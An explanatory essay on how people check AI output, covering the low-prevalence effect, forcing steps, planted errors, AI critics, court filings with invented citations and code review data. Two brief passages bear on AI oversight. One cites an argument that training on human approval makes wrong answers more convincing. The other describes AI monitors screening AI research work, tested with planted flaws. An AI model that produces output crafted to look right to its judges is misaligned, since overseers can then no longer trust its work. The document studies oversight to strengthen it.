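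Whether review helps depends on how common errors are. Let *w* be the share of answers that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong answers that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of right answers that the reviewer overrides. Review removes more errors than it adds when

*h* × *w* > *f* × (1 − *w*), or equivalently *w* > *f* / (*h* + *f*).

The threshold is 12.4 / (20.0 + 12.4), or about 38 percent, for the ordinary reviewer and about 16 percent for the reviewer with money and feedback. These figures make the reviewers look slightly better than they are, because they are based on the assumption that everyone who rejects a wrong answer finds the right one.

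The example is only an illustration, because about half of the chatbot's answers in the experiment were wrong. Real error rates can be far lower. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which AI-written clinical summaries contained made-up content in 1.47 percent of cases and omissions in 3.45 percent. Reviewers probably behave differently when errors are this rare.

### Why people miss rare errors

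Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first measured this difference in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. When they cut the share of displays with a target from 50 to 1 percent, the share of targets people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. It matters in work such as breast cancer screening, where radiologists look for three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

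People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from other objects, or because they become more reluctant to report one. Signal detection theory separates the two. For the reviewer of AI answers, with *h* and *f* as above,

sensitivity = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)
criterion = −[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)] / 2

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Sensitivity is high when a reviewer overrides many wrong answers and few right ones. The criterion is high when a reviewer needs a lot of evidence before objecting to anything.

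Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not change reliably. The shift was not reliably smaller in professional searchers than in novices. The average shift is probably overestimated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

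The same formulas show how a higher criterion would change the results for the 1,000 answers. The reviewer with money and feedback has a sensitivity of about 1.22 and a criterion of about 0.81. Suppose that seeing fewer errors raises the criterion by 0.5 and does not change sensitivity. The reviewer then overrides about 24 percent of the wrong answers and 2.7 percent of the right ones. The number of errors that pass rises from 58 to 76, but the number of right answers lost falls from 70 to 25, so total errors fall from 128 to about 101.

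When errors are rare, most objections are mistaken, so a reviewer who objects less often can improve the overall result. Growing reluctant to object is therefore not simply carelessness, but it does harm when missing an error is much worse than taking an unnecessary second look, as it is in cancer screening.

Reviewers may also miss errors because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 percent of displays. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. A reviewer whose mind has wandered needs a different remedy from one who is attentive but slow to object.

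These results may not carry over well to AI output. Finding a letter T among Ls only requires looking, but finding a false sentence in a fluent summary requires reading and knowledge, so the effect could be larger or smaller.

### Errors within and beyond a reviewer's skill

A reviewer can catch some errors in seconds, such as a total that does not add up or a quotation that is not in the cited document. A reviewer who misses these is in the same position as Ben, who never checked. Other errors are too hard for the reviewer to catch, such as a subtle gap in a proof, or a wrong dose in a summary when the reviewer has no medical training. This reviewer is worse off than Carol, because she knew that her answer failed.

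Getting people to pay more attention can help with the first kind of error but does little for the second, which requires knowledge the reviewer lacks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training AI models on human approval may shift errors from the first kind to the second, because it rewards output that looks correct to the people judging it and so can make wrong answers more convincing.

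### Answering first and other forcing steps

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts a person before they can accept an answer automatically. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where a doctor might have to name a second possible diagnosis before settling on the first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with AI advice:

- Answer first: people choose an answer, then see the AI's suggestion and may change their mind.
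- Wait: people look at the question for 30 seconds before the suggestion appears.
- Ask: people see the suggestion only if they click a button.

The 199 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, saw pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognize the right ingredient and suggested replacing another one. Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and others worked without AI.

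| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| When the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing steps recovered almost half the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong. People followed its wrong choice of ingredient 48 percent of the time with a forcing step and 64 percent without one. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a 30-second wait.

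The bottom row is calculated from the two above it. If people were right on 57 percent of all questions and on 27 percent of the quarter on which the AI was wrong, they were right on (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 ≈ 67 percent of the rest. The forcing steps seem to have raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. At those rates, they raise overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 5 / (5 + 19), or about 21 percent, of the time. With an AI that is wrong on 5 percent of questions, they would lower accuracy by almost 4 points. This estimate is rough, since the 5-point loss could be due to chance, but it shows why a remedy that works when the AI is often wrong may not suit a mostly reliable assistant.

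Forcing steps also make a system less pleasant to use. Participants found the versions with them more complex, and the people who most liked and trusted the AI did worst when it was wrong. A company that chose the version users preferred could easily pick the one in which users missed the most errors.

More recent results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, especially among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. If people accept wrong answers because they are reluctant to think, these are the people who most need such steps to work.

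Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forcing steps on writing tasks, which are closer to office work. The AI gave the 214 participants a draft along with its plan for the task. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to work out how the result would change if one step were different, some did both, and the rest did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the work feel harder. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. Participants nevertheless thought the what-if exercise was more helpful.

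The assumptions exercise may work because it gives people something specific to look for, which a 30-second wait does not. For example, a person who answers 10 cents because they think the bat costs $1.00 could discover the misreading by writing down that assumption.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer helps people catch errors mainly when the two answers differ, so it does little when both give the same intuitive wrong answer. People who answer first may also abandon a correct answer, as students did in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

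### Explanations that make checking cheaper

In the meal experiment, the group that did worst when the AI was wrong had an explanation for every suggestion. Explanations give a reviewer something to examine, but these described the carbohydrates and flavor of the proposed replacements, which did not help people notice that the AI had overlooked an ingredient on the plate.

In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone, according to *AI Watchdog*. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld likewise argue that an explanation is useful to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. In the inequality for when a check is worthwhile, a good explanation lowers *c*, the effort of checking.

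Two explanations of the same wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem show the difference:

- "The total is $1.10 and the bat accounts for $1.00, which leaves 10 cents for the ball."
- "Ball $0.10, bat $1.00. Total: $1.10, as required. Difference: $0.90; the problem requires $1.00."

The first repeats the reasoning that leads people to the lure, so it makes the answer more convincing. The second shows the answer beside each condition and does the subtraction, so the reader only has to compare two numbers. The equivalent for a summary of a long document would be to print the source passage next to each claim.

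This kind of explanation suits errors that a reviewer could recognize but would not bother to look for. It also helps a little with harder errors by breaking a task into parts that the reviewer can judge separately. *AI Watchdog* mentions work in which people were better at verifying and correcting AI data analysis when the system divided the task into smaller goals and assumptions that they could edit. In another result it describes, people relied on wrong answers less often when they saw a partial solution and had to work out the rest than when they saw no explanation, but complete solutions worked better still. Making people work harder therefore doesn't always help them catch errors.

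In 2026 experiments by Jones and colleagues, wrong answers were more persuasive with an argument than alone, so adding explanations indiscriminately can backfire. The evidence also comes from a narrow range of tasks. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most studies of overreliance used multiple-choice decisions with one correct answer. A reader can compare a claim with a source passage, but may have no equivalent way to check whether a business plan is sensible.

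### Showing the AI's uncertainty

An assistant that flags its low-confidence answers could help reviewers focus on those most likely to be wrong. In the same inequality, it would replace the reviewer's guess at *p*, the chance that the answer is wrong, with a better estimate.

Buçinca's team tried a simple version in 2021. When the simulated AI was uncertain, one group saw its confidence as a percentage, along with the explanation. This group did not do significantly better than the group that saw only the explanation. Showing a percentage, at least in this form, is apparently not enough to change how people review an answer.

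*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a more recent online fact-checking experiment in which people did respond to stated confidence, putting less effort into checking when the AI's prediction was confident. Even so, they gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgment.

Reviewers can sensibly spend less effort on confident predictions if the AI is rarely wrong when it is confident. Suppose 80 of the 100 wrong answers in the earlier example are labeled low-confidence. A reviewer who concentrates on the labeled answers is more likely to catch those 80, but the other 20 get less scrutiny than before. The display is therefore only as useful as the confidence scores are accurate. It helps least with lures if the AI is as sure of them as people are, because a high confidence score discourages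 checking, as a strong feeling of rightness does.

Uncertainty labels can also help with errors beyond the reviewer's skill, if the reviewer has someone to ask. A clerk who cannot judge a medical claim can still forward every low-confidence claim to a doctor.

### Planting errors

If people miss errors because they expect few, an organization can add some on purpose. Airports do something similar with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns and explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one. Many countries require the software, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

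Wolfe's group tested seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making people slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only method that helped people detect more rare targets was showing them short bursts of displays in which targets were common and telling them whether they had been right. These bursts also led people to report more targets that were not there.

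Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the planted targets among the real displays instead. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, and a tenth of the 250 real displays contained one. Adding 50 displays with planted Ts, each followed by feedback, raised the share of real Ts that students found, and false alarms remained rare.

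The second experiment tested whether the benefit spreads to other kinds of target. In it, 160 students searched for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were of one kind, students improved only at finding that kind. Students improved somewhat at finding a given kind even when it made up only a fifth of the planted targets.

A third experiment, with 32 students, recorded eye movements. Planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.0 to 75.6 percent. Students looked first at objects resembling the kind of target the researchers planted most often, but they did not inspect more of each display. A fourth experiment suggested that the feedback mattered less than the planted targets themselves, which made targets seem more common.

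These results imply that errors planted in AI output have to resemble the real ones. Reviewers who keep finding planted false citations may get better at spotting those but no better at spotting wrong dosages or missing warnings. An organization therefore has to know what kinds of errors its AI system makes before it can plant useful ones, and reviewers will miss new kinds.

The method also adds a lot of work. In the third experiment, students searched 50 extra displays along with 150 real ones, 30 of which contained a target. The gain of 7.6 percentage points means they found about two more of those targets. That much extra work may be reasonable in airport security, but it would be a lot for checking routine emails. Organizations must also keep the planted errors from reaching customers or patients.

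Planting errors may also make reviewers lose trust in a good tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people used AI to make diagrams with error rates of 10, 30 or 50 percent, and those who saw more errors used it less. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted, as the airport software does, might limit this loss of trust, but the experiment did not test that.

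Feedback on real output can have the opposite effect from feedback on planted errors. Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right. If nearly every message confirms that there was nothing to find, people stop expecting to find anything. Feedback also made Jones and colleagues' students less wary of a reliable assistant. An organization whose AI system is rarely wrong therefore can't expect feedback on ordinary output to help its reviewers the way feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants.

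Other ways of changing what people expect or care about have worked in visual search. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people found more of the real targets after researchers falsely told them they had missed some. In a mammography task, exaggerated reports of missed cancers made people report cancer too readily. An employer would have trouble justifying such deception, and reviewers would stop believing the feedback once they found out.

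The European rule's main safeguard on remote identification is a check by a second person, and the evidence for it is also inconclusive. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. A second reviewer helps most when the first missed an error through a lapse of attention, and least when both reviewers fall for the same lure.

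### A second model as critic

None of these remedies gives a reviewer much new knowledge. A second AI model might, by pointing out errors in the first one's output. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique computer code. It helped people find bugs but also reported some that did not exist.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) measured how many errors current AI systems can find without human help. He planted 100 errors in ten published psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93, because they tended to miss different errors.

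In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The CRT check has the same limitation, since testing an answer against the stated conditions does not reveal an omitted condition. Reviewers who rely on AI critics should therefore look for what is missing, perhaps with a list of what a complete document must contain.

Litvak did not count false alarms, so the figure of 93 does not show how useful the combined critics would be. A critic that objected to every sentence would find all 100 errors. Pooling several systems also pools their mistaken objections. Someone then has to sort the valid objections from the mistaken ones, and a person who cannot judge the original paper may not be able to do that.

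Still, judging a specific objection is often easier than finding an error unprompted. In the bat-and-ball experiments, a short explanation of why 10 cents is wrong helped people much more than just a hint that it is wrong. A critic is therefore likely to be more useful if it identifies the condition an answer breaks and shows the calculation or source passage, so the reviewer can confirm the problem quickly.

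Critics can also make the human reviewer's remaining work harder. If a critic catches 71 of the 100 errors in the 1,000 answers and someone corrects them, the error rate falls from 10 to 2.9 percent, and the reviewer has to find the 29 errors the critic missed among the same 1,000 answers. If people respond to rare errors in text as they do to rare targets in pictures, the reviewer will miss a larger share of errors than before. The total number of errors will probably still fall, but the reviewer will contribute less.

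*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes how AI monitors already do most of the reviewing of AI research work at AI companies and pass possible problems to people. It proposes planting flaws and measuring the share that gets past both the monitors and the human reviewers. It also recommends timing each step from an AI agent's action to the repair, because a surge of warnings could overwhelm the people who handle them. To find out what the human reviewers add, a company could send them some planted flaws without a monitor's warning. These could include both flaws that take seconds to check and flaws that require an expert.

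## Surveys and records of how people check AI at work

A lawyer or programmer can lose a client or a job over a wrong answer, and often has more time to check for errors than people in the experiments with AI assistants had. To find out how people check AI output at work, researchers have surveyed them and counted errors and reviews in court decisions and software records.

### What knowledge workers report

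*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each person described three tasks they had done with it, and 936 examples remained after the researchers removed vague and duplicate ones. For each task, people said whether they had thought critically. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the output.

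People said that they had thought critically in 555 of the examples, or 59 percent. Each extra point of confidence in the AI went with half the odds of critical thinking (the coefficient was −0.69, and *e*^−0.69 ≈ 0.50). If a person had a 59 percent chance of thinking critically about a task, a similar person with one more point of confidence in the AI would have a chance of about 42 percent. The odds were about 30 percent higher for each extra point of confidence in one's own ability to do the task, and 36 percent higher for each extra point of confidence in one's ability to evaluate the output.

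This is roughly what we would expect if people check when checking seems worth the effort. Someone who is confident in the AI thinks its answer is unlikely to be wrong (*p*), and someone who is confident in their ability to evaluate its output thinks a check is likely to fix an error (*d*). But Lee and colleagues did not examine the output, so their results don't show whether people were right to check less. When an AI system does a task well, people have good reason to be confident in it and less need to check its work.

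General trust in AI had no clear relation to critical thinking once the researchers accounted for confidence in each task. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, general trust did predict who followed wrong answers, but Shaw and Nave had not asked people how well they thought the AI could do each problem.

The 59 percent is for critical thinking, which in this survey covered much more than checking AI output. Thirty people described writing a better prompt, and 45 described changing the style of the output. To check the output, 114 compared it with an outside source or their own knowledge. A nurse, for example, compared a leaflet for diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines. Only 23 described checking the sources the AI had cited, though others may have done so without mentioning it.

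People also explained what kept them from thinking critically. Many of their reasons resemble the explanations for why people miss the bat-and-ball problem:

| What got in the way | People who mentioned it, of 319 | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| They trusted the AI to do the task | 83 | The answer feels right |
| They could not get a better answer out of the AI | 72 | Missing skill, as with Carol |
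| They could not judge the answer, often for lack of knowledge | 58 | Missing skill |
| They considered the task trivial | 55 | Not worth the cost |
| They had no time | 44 | Not worth the cost |
| They considered checking to be someone else's job | 11 | Not worth the cost to them |

One salesperson, who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, used AI to save time and had little time left to think about the results. A person who wrote marketing pages left the checking to another part of the team.

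People who misread a question or check too loosely believe they have checked properly, so they are unlikely to report either mistake. The table therefore can't show how common these two failures are at work.

### Why self-reports may be wrong

Someone who skims an AI-written summary and finds nothing odd may honestly report having checked it. Lee and colleagues also noticed that people sometimes confused putting less effort into a task with putting less effort into thinking critically, especially when they were happy with the AI's answer. Before asking their questions, the researchers gave examples of critical thinking, such as checking that code was accurate. The examples helped people recognize when they had thought critically, but may also have suggested what a conscientious worker ought to say.

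Surveys from 2026 differ widely on how often people check AI output. Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, surveyed more than 1,000 employed adults in the United States, and 35 percent said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it (CPA Practice Advisor, *AI Slop Survey*, 2026). In an Omni Calculator survey of more than 400 engineers and engineering students, nearly nine in ten said they verify output before relying on it (Allwork.Space, 2026).

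Engineers may well be more careful than other workers, since their mistakes can injure people. The wording of the engineering survey may also matter. In that survey, 6 percent said they trust AI results without hesitation and 5 percent said they don't trust them at all. These shares and the share who verify add up to about 100 percent, so all three may be answers to one question. If so, "I verify" was the sensible middle option between blind trust and no trust, and we can infer little from it about how often a person checks.

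The 35 percent is also hard to interpret because it could be a share of all workers or only of those who use AI. Resume Now reports that 52 percent of workers say AI plays some role in their workweek. If the 35 percent is a share of all workers, and only those who use AI could have given that answer, it amounts to about two-thirds of users (35 ÷ 52). If it is a share of users alone, most users review AI output fairly often.

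Four months later, the same company reported that 97 percent of workers rely first on their own judgment or that of coworkers and managers, rather than on AI tools and automated systems (recounted in O'Bannon, 2026, *Workplace Trust in AI*). A person could truthfully give that answer and still rarely review AI output, because preferring human judgment doesn't require spending time on review.

People who doubt AI don't necessarily check its answers either. *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job don't trust it* (Desmarais, 2025) reports an earlier survey in which most employees admitted that they did not fact-check AI results before using them at work. These surveys show that many people will admit to not checking, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many do check.

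### Court filings with invented citations

Court decisions provide evidence about checking that doesn't depend on what people remember or admit. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier cases, and language models sometimes invent cases that look real. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about filings that contain invented cases. It listed 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, which sells legal software. The database grew by about five entries a day between those dates, although some may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

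Most of the filings came from people representing themselves, who may not know that AI systems invent cases or how to look one up. But in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) counts more than 800 cases involving licensed lawyers. These lawyers are the closest workplace equivalent of the MIT students who missed CRT problems, because they have the skill to find the error and a strong reason to use it.

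Checking whether a case exists takes very little work. Hicks describes a free online tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project that opens the case a citation refers to. A version for software developers compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million in the project's collection and flags those it cannot find.

A citation to a real case can still be wrong if the case does not support the lawyer's point, just as 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem gives the right total but the wrong difference. Someone has to read the case to confirm that it supports the point. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors. In 53 percent, the case did not exist. In 26 percent, the filing misrepresented a real case, and another 20 percent were false quotations.

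So a quick lookup would have exposed about half of these errors, but not necessarily half of all the errors in AI-written filings. Opponents and judges can do the same lookup, so invented cases are the easiest errors to discover. Subtle misreadings of real cases are probably more common than the 26 percent suggests.

### One filing and the lawyers behind it

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply to the airline's request to dismiss the claim. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports their explanation that their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist and included invented quotations.

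Judge P. Kevin Castel's decision of 22 June 2023 describes how two lawyers failed to catch the made-up cases in the filing. Steven Schwartz researched and wrote it, and Peter LoDuca signed it after reading it for style and grammar but without looking up the cases. Schwartz had searched for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it, but he cited it anyway. He told the judge that he had not believed ChatGPT could make up a case.

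Schwartz therefore resembles Carol more than Ben, because he kept the answer after it failed his check. But Carol knew that 10 cents was wrong, while Schwartz believed that ChatGPT could not invent cases and concluded that the missing ones were just hard to find. LoDuca could not have caught the error by reading, because ChatGPT writes equally fluent prose about real and invented cases.

When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two lawyers first stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, citing "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court." He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of a decision. Charlotin notes that the judge punished them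 for failing to correct the error promptly as well as for making it.

People sometimes consciously avoid checking an answer because they would rather not know it is wrong, as may happen with a lawyer who has already filed invented cases. The CRT cannot reveal this motive, because learning that 10 cents is wrong is hardly embarrassing.

At the research stage, the check would have been worth its cost by almost any estimate. At two minutes per lookup and $300 an hour for a lawyer's time, checking six citations costs $60. If a lookup always exposes an invented case and the $5,000 fine is the only loss, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an invented case exceeds 60 / 5,000, or 1.2 percent. If opponents and judges discover only one invented case in ten, the threshold rises to 12 percent. Schwartz's explanation implies that he put the chance at zero, so no fine, however large, would have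 made checking seem worthwhile to him.

ChatGPT had been out for only about seven months when Castel ruled, so Schwartz's belief was easier to excuse than it would be today. Lawyers who should know better have continued to make the same error. In 2026, a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, cited a nonexistent case to the High Court while defending a decision to prosecute a boy. HeadTopics' *CPS Prosecutor Cites Fictitious AI Case in High Court Rape Trial* reports that the citation came from an AI-generated answer to an internet search. The prosecutor said she had meant to cite a much older decision. The judges found this explanation unsatisfactory but accepted that the error had not changed the outcome.

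The prosecution service's AI policy already required people to check the information, according to Realtid's *Åklagare hänvisade till påhittad dom*, a Swedish news report. Such a rule makes someone responsible for checking but doesn't ensure that they do it.

### What a count of failures leaves out

Legal Reader reports 574 American cases for the first half of 2026, compared with 526 for all of 2025, so the rate has more than doubled. But a filing enters Charlotin's database only if someone used AI to prepare it, nobody removed the invented material, someone discovered it, and a court found or implied in a decision that a party had relied on it. A change in any of these steps can raise the count.

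For example, if the number of AI-assisted filings, the share of invented cases that opponents and judges discover, and the share of discoveries that are added to the database each rose by 30 percent, the count would grow by a factor of 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2. That is about as much as it did grow, and it would happen even if filers checked as often as before. All three increases are plausible. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of law students in summer jobs at firms had used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier, and courts and opposing lawyers now know what to look for.

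To turn the count into a failure rate, we would need to know how many filings contained AI-written citations and how many invented cases the filers removed. Nobody records either number. If a lawyer looks up six citations and deletes two that are invented, no court record shows it. The 2,184 entries in the database could therefore be exceptions among filers who generally check their citations, or a small part of a widespread failure to check.

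British counts of court cases involving problems with AI depend on the method. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 across the United Kingdom by late October in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), but he includes suspected cases. Realtid reports that he believes many more remain hidden because lower courts often don't publish their decisions.

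Not every case in such counts is a missed check, either. In one of the Bureau's cases, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a victim's mother into a statement that would make the judge weep. Copilot produced what the officer requested, and the judges objected to the request itself.

### Code review at a software company

Software companies record successful work as well as failures, so researchers can use their data to calculate a failure rate, which they cannot do with court cases. Programmers usually propose each change to shared code in a *pull request*, which a colleague can review before anyone merges it. If a merged change causes trouble, someone can undo it with a *revert*.

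*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labeled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

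The company's total number of pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

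These percentages make it sound as if people did less reviewing, but the numbers behind them had tripled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026, which divide up roughly as follows:

| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
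| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number they approved without a comment nearly tripled, and the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. An approval without a comment doesn't prove that the reviewer failed to check, since a careful reviewer may find nothing wrong. But in the records it looks the same as an approval from someone who never opened the file, just as Ben's and Carol's answers look the same on the CRT.

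### Why revert rates stayed flat

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, whereas we might expect it to rise if reviewers had begun to let many more bad changes through. The share that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality, because it stays high when reviewers approve everything.

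The revert rate is better evidence, but it depends on more than the quality of review. Let *q* be the share of changes that contain a defect, *r* the share of those defects that reviewers catch before merging, and *n* the share of the remaining defects that someone later notices and undoes with a revert. Then

revert rate = *q* × (1 − *r*) × *n*.

An invented example shows how the revert rate can stay flat while checking gets worse. Suppose that a tenth of changes have a defect, reviewers catch half of them, and developers later revert 40 percent of the rest. The revert rate is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 2 percent, and 3 percent of changes leave a defect in the product. Now suppose that hurried reviewers catch only a quarter of the defects, and that developers know the code less well and revert only 27 percent of the rest. The revert rate is still about 2 percent (0.10 × 0.75 × 0.27), but about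 5.5 percent of changes leave a defect in the product. A flat rate could equally well mean that AI reviewers caught what people missed, or that the new code had fewer defects.

Developers can also repair a defect with a new change instead of a revert. He's team estimated that bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times by April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. However, in the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same body of code. The researchers concluded that quality did not suddenly drop, but accepted that their measures would miss outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

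It is also unclear why reviewers commented on a smaller share of the code. They had twice as much to review, most of it came from AI, automated reviewers had often looked at it first, and the company had begun to approve some changes automatically. Any of these could make a person less thorough.

One comparison suggests that the workload mattered more than trust in AI-written code. After the goal was in place, AI-written pull requests received about 9 percent more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They also took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to a merge, and people were no less likely to review them. The comparison is imperfect because developers may use AI for different kinds of changes, but it is consistent with reviewers still examining code and being unable to keep up with the amount of it.
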